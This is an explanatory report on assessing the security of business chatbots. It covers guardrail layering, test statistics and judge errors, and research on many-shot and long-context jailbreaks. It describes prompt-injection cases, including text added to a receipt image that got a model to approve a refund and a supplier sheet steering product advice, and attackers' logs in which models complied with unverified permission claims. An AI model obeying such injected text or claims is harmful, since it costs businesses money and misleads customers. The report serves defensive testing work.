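# Security assessment of language models in business use: long-context weaknesses and layered guardrails

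## What a deployed language model consists of, and where its defences sit

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from all the text before it. Businesses rent such models from providers or run their own copies, and use them to answer customers, search internal documents, check claims and issue refunds. A security assessment of such a system estimates how easily someone could turn it against the business or its customers. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the consultancy's own commercial testing, which included more than 100 assessments involving generative AI in 2025. Its testers frequently found that they could manipulate a model by planting instructions in its input. Kroll sells such tests and doesn't publish a rate, so its account supports only the general claim that this weakness is common.

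Providers train their models to decline harmful requests, and businesses can add their own checks around the model. The central question of an assessment is whether these checks reduce the risk that remains after training. To answer it, assessors need to know where each defence sits.

### One message through the system

Suppose a customer of a kitchenware retailer writes in the chat window that a kettle bought three weeks ago has stopped working, and asks for a refund. The message goes first to the application, the retailer's own software, which builds a much longer text around it. This text begins with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions of the operator, the business that runs the application. These instructions might confine the assistant to the retailer's products and orders. The application then adds earlier messages, relevant documents, and descriptions of any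 tools the model may call, such as an order lookup. Many systems find the documents by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step picks passages from a document store and the application adds them to the request. For the kettle, these would be the returns policy and the warranty sheet.

A guardrail may check the request before the model receives it. A guardrail is a check, separate from the model's answer generation, that can block, alter or flag an input, an output or an action. An online pharmacy that Kroll tested used a filter at this point to check each prompt and block those it classified as attacks.

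If the message passes, the model generates output. If the output is a tool call rather than an answer, the application looks up the order, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. A guardrail may then check the draft answer for, say, another customer's address. Another may check a proposed action, for example by comparing the refund with the price on record before any money moves. The application sends the answer only after these steps.

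Layered guardrails are guardrails of different kinds placed around one model so that one can catch what another misses. AWS's *Threats and mitigations*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends this arrangement, with inputs checked at several stages and outputs validated before they reach users. The technology doesn't require it, so a retailer can launch with only a system prompt and the model's training between the customer and the refund tool.

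### Why instructions and documents carry no fixed authority

Models process text as tokens, which are word pieces. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. The request about the kettle might consist of 2,000 tokens of system prompt, 6,000 tokens of policy documents and 30 tokens from the customer. The customer would then have written less than 0.5% of the text the model uses to produce its answer.

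The system prompt, the user's messages and any documents reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers label which text came from the operator and which from the user, and a provider can stop users from forging them, but the markers are also just tokens. During training, the provider rewards the model for following the operator over the user and for treating documents as material to read. This gives the model a strong tendency to behave that way, but nothing in the model enforces it. A language model has no equivalent of the permission check that a database runs before deleting a record, which applies however the request is worded. The model processes the system prompt and a document such as a warranty sheet with the same computation, so a sentence in the document can sway the output.

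Kroll tested a retailer's refund system in which customers uploaded a picture of a receipt and a model checked it against the purchase records. The application then paid the refund or passed doubtful cases to a person. Kroll's testers added text to the receipt image and got the model to approve a refund immediately, without manual review. The application had supplied the image as evidence, but the model treated the added text as an instruction.

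### What carries over from one message to the next

A business usually reaches a model through an API, an interface by which one program calls another. The model usually keeps nothing between calls, so the application keeps the conversation continuous by resending the history each time. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, explains that each turn's input contains all the previous conversation plus the new message, and that the model's answer becomes part of the next turn's input. If a customer replies "yes, the blue one", the model can interpret the reply only because the application has sent the question again.

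Conversation state is everything that passes from one exchange to the next: earlier messages, summaries, stored memory and tool results. Some providers now offer to store part of it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe an interface in which a new call can refer to an earlier one by its identifier while Google's servers keep the state. For discounted deferred calls, they keep it for seven days. Wherever the earlier text is stored, it still has to reach the model to affect the answer.

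The model has no independent record to check the history it receives against. If a summary misstates what the customer asked for, or an earlier message falsely records a manager's approval, the model has only the faulty version to work from. The history is therefore only as trustworthy as the place where the application stores it.

Histories also grow until they reach the limit of the context window, which is all the text a model can read at once when it produces its next answer, measured in tokens. Anthropic counts both the answer and the whole request, including images and tool definitions, towards this limit. AWS warns that overfilling the window can make a model lose earlier instructions, and that attackers can exploit this by flooding it. However, Anthropic's API rejects an input that exceeds the window, so an instruction could go missing there only if something had already shortened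 the history. For example, an application might drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, the company's own chat product summarises earlier messages as a conversation nears the limit, provided the user has enabled code execution.

### How much current models can read

In late 2026, most leading models have a context window of about a million tokens, which is 600,000 to 800,000 English words by Google's ratio. Google's *Long context* compares this to eight average-length novels and notes that earlier models could process only 8,000 tokens at a time. The sizes in the table come from the providers' own pages: Anthropic's *Models overview*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, xAI's *grok-4.6* and Google Cloud's release notes, which also cover models that Google hosts for other developers.

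| Models | Context window (tokens) | Further limits | Provider's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 1 million | At most 128,000 tokens of output | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | At most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen | 1,048,576 | Input and output share the limit | Google Cloud |
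| Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0, Muse Ember 1.0 and Muse Spark 1.3 | 1 million | None given | Google Cloud |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | Up to 1 million | None given | Google Cloud |
| Grok 4.6 | 500,000 | Different rates above 200,000 tokens | xAI |

GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's latest model. *OpenAI API models*, from endoflife.date's independent list of software versions, dates GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November 2026. A model's context window also depends on the product it is used in. Claude Opus 4.6 can read a million tokens through Anthropic's API, 500,000 in the company's paid chat product and 200,000 in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic application.

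Businesses fill these windows to avoid losing information they need. With a short window, a developer must drop old messages, summarise them or search for a few relevant passages, and any of these can lose the one clause that decides a case. Google suggests supplying all the relevant information at the outset, and Google Cloud's *Long context* describes putting everything into the window as the default starting point. For the retailer, that could mean the full returns policy and all of a customer's correspondence. Some developers also include hundreds or thousands of worked examples, which Google says can perform about as well as further training. One customer in Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* values keeping every signal in view from first alert to remediation, without repeated summarising.

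That last reason comes from a testimonial on a seller's page, and sellers are more cautious in their documentation. Anthropic states that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, and Google advises developers not to pass tokens that a task does not need. Long inputs are also expensive. OpenAI doubles the input price of a whole request once the prompt passes 272,000 tokens, so a 900,000-token prompt to GPT-6 Astra costs about $18 at the uncached rate, excluding output. Length can also affect safety. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusal rates rose in some models and fell in others when prompts were padded.

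### What separates refusal training from guardrails

Refusal training makes the model itself decline harmful or forbidden requests. The provider trains the model on such requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining, until refusal becomes the likely response. This learned behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so every copy of the model includes it.

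It is controlled by whoever trains the model. A business that rents a model can switch to a different one and can sometimes adjust the one it has. Google Cloud offers fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's examples, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but OpenAI does not offer it for GPT-6 Astra. The business more often controls the guardrails, which it can write, buy or switch off.

Providers also run guardrails, so an assessor who measures a "bare" model as a baseline may already be measuring a model with a guardrail. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, that model and Claude Mythos 5 share the same specifications, but only Fable 5 comes with safety classifiers, programs that sort text into categories and can decline a request. A customer who receives a refusal may have no way to tell whether the model or a classifier produced it. Hadeliya and colleagues similarly could not fully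 separate the effects of API providers' filters from the behaviour of the underlying models in their experiments.

The defences also work from different information. Refusal training acts on everything in the context window, because the model processes all of it to generate the next token. The model cannot take account of anything outside the window, such as a customer's six earlier refund claims, unless the application includes it. A guardrail receives whatever the application passes to it. That may be much less than the model processes, perhaps only the latest message, in which case the guardrail does not check an instruction inside the warranty sheet. It may also be more, such as the account's full refund record and the exact sum in the proposed payment.

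Some defences take longer to update than others. A business gets better refusal training when the provider releases a new version of the model. The retailer can lower a refund ceiling in its payment software the same afternoon it decides to. A guardrail that is itself a trained model takes longer to update than the ceiling, since someone has to collect examples and retrain it.

The system prompt is not a guardrail, though operators are tempted to use it as one because it is equally quick to edit. An instruction in the prompt that forbids refunds above $50 works only if the model follows it, as it was trained to do. A limit set in the payment software applies whatever the model writes.

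AWS adds least privilege, which means giving each agent (a model that can act through tools) only the access its task requires. This precaution does not rely on judging text. Kroll examined a telephone support agent that could read callers' transactions and reset their passwords. A successful attack could have disclosed the transactions and given the attacker control of the account. Without the reset tool, the agent could not have handed over the account, but some callers would have had to wait for a person to reset their passwords.

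### Naming the attacks and measuring them

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets the model to do something its training or instructions forbid. A harmless example is a customer getting the retailer's assistant to write a birthday poem when the retailer has restricted it to kitchenware. In a prompt injection, the model reads text containing instructions, such as a document or web page, and follows them against the operator's wishes. For example, a supplier might add a line to its product sheet asking AI systems to list its kettle first. When a customer asks for advice on kettles, the assistant retrieves the sheet and lists that kettle first. The attacker here is the supplier rather than the customer, who gets worse advice as a result.

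Sources use the term "prompt injection" differently. Kroll applies it to what users type as well as to documents, so a vendor's count of injections may include attacks that others would call jailbreaks. The doctored receipt is a borderline case, since the user was the attacker. It counts as injection because the instruction was in material that the application had asked the model to examine.

Either attack can be single-turn, made in one message, or multi-turn, adapting over several exchanges. An adaptive attacker changes approach in response to the defences they meet. A person with a motive will do this, which a fixed list of test prompts cannot reproduce.

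Four measures recur in assessments:

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, as scored by the test's judge, which may be a person or another model.
- Unsafe recall is the share of truly unsafe inputs or outputs that a guardrail flags.
- False-block rate is the share of harmless exchanges that a guardrail blocks.
- Residual risk is the chance and cost of harm that remain once all defences are in place.

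The online pharmacy shows why residual risk needs its own estimate. Its filter was running when Kroll's testers got past it and made the assistant give inaccurate drug information. The pharmacy's residual risk includes the likelihood that someone else would do the same, and the harm to a patient who relied on the answer.

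## Planning the assessment: what can go wrong, which configuration to test, how many trials

The kitchenware retailer now plans to open its support assistant to every customer. The assistant reads order records and policy documents, can issue refunds, and will handle 1,000,000 exchanges a month. The retailer wants to know how often someone could misuse it, but testers can't measure that until someone writes down what counts as a failure.

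### Possible losses and how to recognise them

A useful failure condition is one that two people would apply in the same way to the same test. The retailer might write these:

| Possible loss | A test counts as a failure when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data disclosure | An answer contains personal data from another customer's order | Search for details planted in the test records |
| Unauthorised refund | The payment system pays a refund that the written policy does not allow for that order, or pays back more than the customer spent | Payment ledger, compared with the order and the policy |
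| Harmful answer | The answer recommends something that the product's safety sheet warns against | A judge who has the safety sheet |
| Off-topic answer | The answer completes a task unconnected with the retailer's products, orders or policies | A judge who has a list of settled borderline cases |

Testers can attack a copy of the system that contains invented customers and a payment account with no real money. If each customer lives on a street whose name appears nowhere else, searching the answers for these names will find most leaks. The search will miss paraphrases, such as a remark that another customer lives near the harbour, so someone still has to read a sample of the answers.

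The refund condition depends on the ledger rather than the conversation. If the assistant writes that it has approved a refund but no money moves, the attacker has not obtained one. The retailer should still record this as a separate failure, because a customer could rely on the promise.

The results should report the four rates separately, because a single average would hide how much the failures differ in seriousness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences are. Twenty birthday poems a day would use a little of the retailer's computing time, while twenty leaked addresses a day could put customers in danger.

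### Frameworks and legal duties

Published lists of risks can show the retailer what it has overlooked. The best known comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications to 3 August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the categories run in this order:

1. Prompt injection
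2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, meaning more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption, such as running up the operator's computing bill
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure, which includes leaks of the system prompt
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the search step in RAG
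10. Improper output handling

The OWASP list mixes causes with consequences. Data disclosure is a loss, while prompt injection can cause several of the losses in the retailer's table. OWASP's definition of prompt injection, like Kroll's, includes input typed by the user, so its top category covers many jailbreaks. The list has no separate category for off-topic answers, and the retailer's table has no row for unbounded consumption. For that risk, OWASP advises limiting how many requests one source can make in a given time.

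The ranking is weaker evidence of how often each problem occurs. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 incident records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. These records supplied a quarter of each category's score, and a vote among practitioners supplied the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count could also be low because businesses don't notice such attacks, don't report them or rarely suffer them. The retailer can use the list to decide what to test, but not to estimate how likely each problem is.

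OWASP mainly recommends assuming that someone will eventually fool the model, and limiting what the model can then do. In OWASP's announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10, calls for "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do". Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that businesses will misread this advice and pile up approval steps. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it is new each time the agent runs, and that fast detection and correction would work better. His objection has some force for an agent that writes software, but less for a control such as a fixed refund limit.

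Other OWASP projects cover how to run a test. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* describes tests at four layers: application, model, data and infrastructure. It dates version 1.0 of the guide to November 2025, and OWASP still lists the guide as an incubator project. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* sets out the steps in order: defining the scope, understanding the system, identifying threats, writing attack scenarios, running them and assessing the risk. To write the scenarios, testers can use MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. OWASP maps its Top 10 to ATLAS, so testers can look up the techniques relevant to each risk.

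NIST's guidance mostly covers how an organisation manages risk. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary, and the agency is revising the 2023 version. The framework's companion for generative AI, AI 600-1, concentrates on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. The actions that AI 600-1 suggests, as listed in *Measure 2* on the third-party site myctrl.tools, include checking claims about a model's capabilities with empirically validated methods and using a purpose-built test environment. Following this advice, the retailer would test a vendor's claim that its product blocks attacks.

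NIST is also writing a profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, in December 2025 as IR 8596. In mid-November 2026, NIST was still reviewing comments, according to the project's renamed page, *Cyber SI Profile*. A retailer can borrow ideas from the draft, but a contract that requires compliance with it would refer to a text that is likely to change.

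Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for high-risk systems, which must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's examples of stand-alone uses are employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A shop's support assistant doesn't obviously belong among them, though it might if the retailer also let it decide who may pay by instalments.

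The postponement does not cover the transparency duties in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. These duties include making sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The Act also applies to businesses outside Europe that place AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains.

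The retailer must choose its own attacks, number of trials and acceptable failure rate. NIST's framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, and Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate".

### Evidence from attackers' own logs

Testers tend to try the attacks that interest them, which may differ from those that real attackers use. *Keep going bro you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, provides some direct evidence of what real attackers do. Talos collected prompt logs that coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had left on machines attackers had used. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

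Talos found no sophisticated technical tricks in these logs, and most of the attackers got the models to comply by making plain, unverified claims that they had permission. A test plan with only elaborate attacks would therefore miss this approach. The retailer should also test with customers who calmly assert something false, for example that a shop manager has already agreed to the refund. Honest customers say such things too, so telling true claims from false ones requires checking the shop's own record of approvals.

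In one case, a model began to object to helping a man build a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had written the basic version. Scoring only the final message would have recorded a refusal. The retailer should therefore score the whole conversation and count a failure if money moved at any point, whatever the assistant wrote afterwards.

The study has limits as a guide to customer support. The attackers it observed had left their logs exposed, so they may be less skilled than those who don't. They were also using tools whose legitimate customers include security researchers, so the providers can't refuse all work on software weaknesses. One attacker switched from a restricted model to an unrestricted one. Someone trying to get money from the retailer can't switch models, because only the retailer's assistant is connected to its refund tool.

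Talos also uses "guardrails" to mean any protection the AI providers had in place, including the models' trained refusals. It found that these gave little protection, but the retailer can't use that finding to judge separate checks that a business adds. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that companies should build their own guardrails. The advice is reasonable, but it comes from a company that sells AI security products, and the logs provide no test of it.

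### Which configuration to test

A model's score can change greatly with the text and software around it. In August 2025, for example, the security company SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against OpenAI's newly released GPT-5 (*GPT-5 Under Fire*, 2025). It ran them with no system prompt, with a basic prompt containing generic safety instructions, and with a "hardened" prompt produced by its own product. It then compared the results with those of an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o. Higher scores are better.

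| Model | System prompt | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 |
| GPT-5 | Hardened | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 |
| GPT-4o | None | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | 72.03 |
| GPT-4o | Hardened | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | 98.82 |

GPT-5's overall score rose from 11 to 57 with the basic prompt, partly because SPLX's business-alignment category includes refusing tasks outside the business's field. Without a system prompt, the model has no information about what that field is. The retailer would never launch its assistant without a system prompt, so the score of 11 is of little use to it.

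With the hardened prompt, GPT-5's overall score fell by two points, although security rose by 12 points and business alignment by 24. Safety fell by almost six, and the fourth category, hallucination and trustworthiness, stayed at 100. The plain average of the four categories rose from about 61 to 69, so SPLX must have combined them in some other way, which it doesn't explain. If the overall score is a weighted average with fixed weights, safety would need at least 70% of the weight to produce the published figures. A retailer worried mainly about refunds and leaks might weight the categories differently and prefer the hardened prompt.

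The effect also varied between models. The basic prompt raised GPT-5's security score by 41 points and lowered GPT-4o's by almost 30. A business that changes its model needs to repeat the test, because its old system prompt may have a different effect.

SPLX, which sells a runtime guardrail, concludes that one is indispensable, but its table contains no configuration with that guardrail switched on. The results show that the system prompt matters, but they can't show whether a runtime guardrail would have done better. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-5 several times since the test, most recently with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the scores shouldn't be read as a description of current models.

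SPLX describes GPT-5 without a system prompt as the "raw, unguarded model". OpenAI has not released GPT-5's weights, so SPLX must have tested it through a hosted service, along with any filters the host was running. As in any test through an API, those filters, rather than refusal training, may have stopped some of the attacks.

Testers can reduce the confusion by recording the distinct code, if any, that the API returns when a filter intervenes. They can also run a model with published weights on their own machines, without a provider's filters, though the result applies only to that model. The uncertainty matters less for the retailer's purchasing decision, because the retailer can test the service as delivered, then add its own guardrails and test again. The distinction becomes important if the retailer changes hosts, because the new host may run the same model with different filters.

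The retailer should therefore run the same attacks on at least two configurations, the complete system that customers will use and the same system with its own guardrails off. The records should include the date, the exact model version, the system prompt, documents, tools and guardrail settings. They should also list results separately for each kind of attack. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) recommends publishing success rates by family of attack strategy, and multi-turn attacks need their own trials.

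### How many trials

Suppose testers make *n* independent attacks and a share *p* succeed. The 95% confidence interval extends on each side of the measured rate by approximately

1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The square root estimates the standard deviation of the measured rate, which is how much the rate would vary if the testers repeated the whole test many times. For a bell-shaped distribution, about 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true value. If 100 out of 1,000 attacks succeed, the half-width is 1.9 percentage points, giving a range of roughly 8% to 12%. With 30 successes in 300 attacks, the half-width is 3.4 points. Halving the half-width takes four times as many trials.

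This arithmetic can be applied to SPLX's figures. If each category score were a simple pass rate on 250 prompts, an even split of 1,000, the margin on the difference between two scores would be almost nine points. GPT-5's 12-point gain in security would be larger than that margin, but its loss of almost six points in safety could be chance. This is only a rough guide, because SPLX doesn't say how many prompts each category had, and using the same prompts in both configurations would usually narrow the margin.

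The formula breaks down when no attack succeeds, because it then gives a margin of zero. Testers can instead estimate the highest true success rate that could plausibly have produced this result. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 300 independent attacks all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Having no successes in 300 trials is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of up to about 1%. More generally, the upper limit on the success rate after *n* trials without a success is about 3/*n*.

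The number of failures behind a 1% rate depends on whether it is a percentage of attacks or of all exchanges. ASR is the percentage of attack attempts that succeed. If one in 1,000 of the assistant's million monthly exchanges were an attack, an ASR of 1% would mean about 10 successful attacks a month. Some failures happen without an attacker, such as when a customer asks about a delivery and the assistant reveals a stranger's address. If this happened in 1% of all exchanges, there would be 10,000 leaks a month. To show with the same confidence that there are no more than 10 leaks a month, the retailer would need to run 300,000 ordinary test exchanges without a leak.

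Few businesses will have the money to run and check that many trials, which is a practical reason to use limits that don't depend on the model's behaviour. If the order lookup can return only the logged-in customer's records, testers can examine that rule directly and try its edge cases, without having to estimate how often the model would misuse records it can't reach.

The calculations also assume that the trials are independent, and test sets often aren't. A tester may write 10 attacks and produce 30 rewordings of each. If one version fails, the others probably will too. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

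*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *m* is the number of versions of each attack and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 30 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. If all of them fail, the upper limit is nearer 15% than 1%. Ten more attacks of a new kind would teach the retailer more than another hundred rewordings.

Real attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker who adapts to earlier failures may do better. The retailer should therefore report the chance of success for a persistent attacker as well as for a single attempt, and its test should include any limit on repeated requests.

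### When the judge is wrong

Someone has to decide whether each attack succeeded. For thousands of answers this is usually another language model, and its mistakes change the measured rate. Let *s* be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. If the true rate is *p*, the measured rate will on average be

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

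If the true success rate is 2%, a judge that recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly marks 5% of failures as successes gives a measured rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true one. Nearly all the attacks failed, so even a small error rate among them produces more false successes than real ones. When attacks succeed often, the measured rate can instead be too low. The same judge gives a measured rate of 47.5% when the true rate is 50%.

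These errors also affect the comparison between a system with guardrails and one without. Suppose a guardrail cuts the true success rate from 10% to 2%. With the same judge, the measured rate would fall from 13.5% to 6.7%, so a fivefold improvement would look like a twofold one. If the testers know *s* and *f*, they can recover the true rate from (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). To estimate *s* and *f*, people need to label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The correction depends on the quality of that sample, and it fails if the judge's error rates differ between the two configurations.

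A guardrail may replace a blocked answer with a standard apology, which is much easier for the judge to classify than an evasive answer from the model, so the judge's error rate can easily differ with and without the guardrail. A more serious problem arises if the judge and the guardrail use the same underlying model. An attack that the guardrail fails to recognise as harmful may then look harmless to the judge as well, and the test will record a successful defence.

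When the judge marks few attacks as successes, people can read all of them and remove any that were marked wrongly. They also need to read a random sample of the attacks marked as failures to look for successes the judge missed. For refunds, the retailer can avoid most of this work by counting the payments in the test ledger.

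## Testing long prompts: how length weakens refusals

The retailer's assistant usually sends its model about 8,000 tokens, but the model can accept a million. Hadeliya and colleagues note that earlier safety evaluations used short prompts. A model that refuses reliably in those tests may behave differently when the prompt also includes two years of a customer's correspondence, so the retailer also needs to test forbidden requests in longer prompts.

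### Many-shot jailbreaking

The concern about length dates largely from an attack that needs a long prompt to work. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) gave models a single query containing an invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, with the real question at the end. The attack failed completely on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256. On a set of malicious requests, the rate of harmful answers was still rising when prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

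The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next English word. Refusal training makes a refusal likely, but each harmful example makes a harmful answer a little more likely, and enough examples outweigh the training. Anil and colleagues found that extra examples improved performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, in the same mathematical pattern as the attack. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the attack and the useful ability share a mechanism. If they do, providers may struggle to remove the weakness without damaging the ability.

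GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B had the same weakness. In a test of yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make them adopt the harmful behaviour. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to need fewer examples than smaller ones. All of these models are far older than those a business would choose today, so the results are more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting how often current models would fail.

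The basic form of the attack also requires API access, because chat products such as ChatGPT did not let users insert invented past turns. The retailer's customers cannot insert them either, since they type a message and the application builds the rest of the prompt, but they can still paste in a long text that resembles a dialogue. The retailer could cause a mild version of the problem itself. If it supplied 300 past refund decisions as worked examples and many of them were too generous, the model might learn to be generous.

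### The power law

To measure the effect precisely, Anil and colleagues took harmful answers written in advance and recorded the probability that the model gave to each. They then took the negative logarithm of this probability, called the negative log-likelihood. A high value means that the answer is unlikely. This measure can detect a change even when harmful answers are too rare to appear in a sample. Averaged over many questions, its value after *n* examples followed a power law:

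*C* · *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

*C* determines how unlikely the harmful answer is when there are few examples. The exponent *α* determines how quickly adding examples makes it more likely. *K* is a floor that the value can't fall below, however many examples the attacker adds.

The table below converts the formula back into likelihoods, using *e* raised to the negative of its value. The numbers are invented for illustration.

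| Examples | *C* = 8, *α* = 0.5, *K* = 0 | *C* doubled to 16 | *α* halved to 0.25 | *K* raised to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% | 1.8% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% | 3.9% |

Doubling *C* quadruples the number of examples an attacker needs to reach a given likelihood, for example from 64 to 256 for a likelihood of 37%. This is a real improvement in a short context window, but a window that grows from 8,000 tokens to a million has room for 125 times as many examples. Halving *α* slows the attack much more at high example counts, and raising *K* to 3 keeps the likelihood below 5% at any length.

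These likelihoods apply to one wording of a harmful answer. A model can give a harmful answer in many other words, so the likelihoods are not attack success rates.

### Defences that moved the curve

Anil and colleagues used the formula to judge defences and found that ordinary refusal training raised *C* but did not reduce the exponent *α*. They then trained models specifically against the attack, using prompts with up to ten examples, and tested them with longer ones. Again, *α* hardly changed. The models became harder to jailbreak with short prompts, but every further example still helped the attacker.

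Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked much better in one case. Attacks with 205 examples and requests involving deception succeeded 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusals at the front reduced this only to 54%, but adding written warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. An operator can add such warnings without retraining the model. But like the rest of the system prompt, they work only if the model follows them, and Anil and colleagues left the warnings' effect on ordinary use for later work. A retailer that tries them should also test them on harmless requests and on attacks written by someone who knows about them.

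In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a better result by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with published weights, on about 4,000 examples that mixed attacks and proper responses with ordinary conversations. This flattened the curve, and on some test sets adding examples to the prompt no longer helped the attacker. At the greatest length tested, usually 48 examples, the model judges found almost no successful attacks. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before fine-tuning.

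The difference may come from the length of the training prompts. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts at least as long as those in their tests. The flat curve might therefore hold only up to the lengths used in training. Ackerman and Panickssery worked within a window of 8,192 tokens, and they project that attacks on one of their test sets would start working at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is about a thirtieth of what today's leading models can read.

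The application can also remove from the user's text any markers that label turns as coming from the user or the assistant. This step alone eliminated jailbreaks in three of the four test sets, although attackers can imitate a dialogue in other ways. Combining marker removal with fine-tuning gave the best protection.

A shorter context window would also limit the attack, but Anil and colleagues reject this because it makes the model less useful. The retailer could instead keep a long window for its own documents and limit only what customers type. A 2,000-token limit would leave room for about 16 examples, at the ratio of roughly 125 tokens per example in Ackerman and Panickssery's projection. The limit has to cover the whole conversation, or a customer could spread the text over several messages. This guardrail doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it does nothing about long documents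 from other sources.

### Length without harmful examples

Later work questioned whether the examples had to be harmful. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They excluded most API-only models because of the providers' built-in filters. They selected 50 harmful requests from their test data, all of which models refused when asked directly. They ran each experiment five times, with the examples in a different order each time.

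The researchers first varied the number of examples while keeping the total length the same. The attack's success depended mainly on the length. They then replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, ordinary prose or meaningless placeholder text. Harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones. On the Llama models, harmless examples worked better than harmful ones, and meaningless text worked at least as well as harmful ones.

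Before Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions, only harmful examples in long prompts weakened its refusals. After that training, it resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Refusal training may have taught it to resist a recognisable pattern of harmful questions without making its refusals reliable in long prompts generally. Kim and colleagues say this needs further investigation.

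The evidence does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that length is the main factor. Most of the experiments also used an instruction that gave the model a malicious role. When the researchers used a safe instruction instead, the models largely resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. Long filler therefore mostly weakened refusals when the prompt also contained another attack. With only 50 requests, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reordering the examples doesn't reduce that margin much, because it adds no new requests.

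The curves were also uneven. With the malicious instruction, success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. When prose replaced the examples, the first peak usually came later, between about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. The power law describes the likelihood of a fixed answer, not the success rate, so these curves don't directly contradict it. But a tester who compares only a short prompt with a long one could miss the length at which attacks succeed most often.

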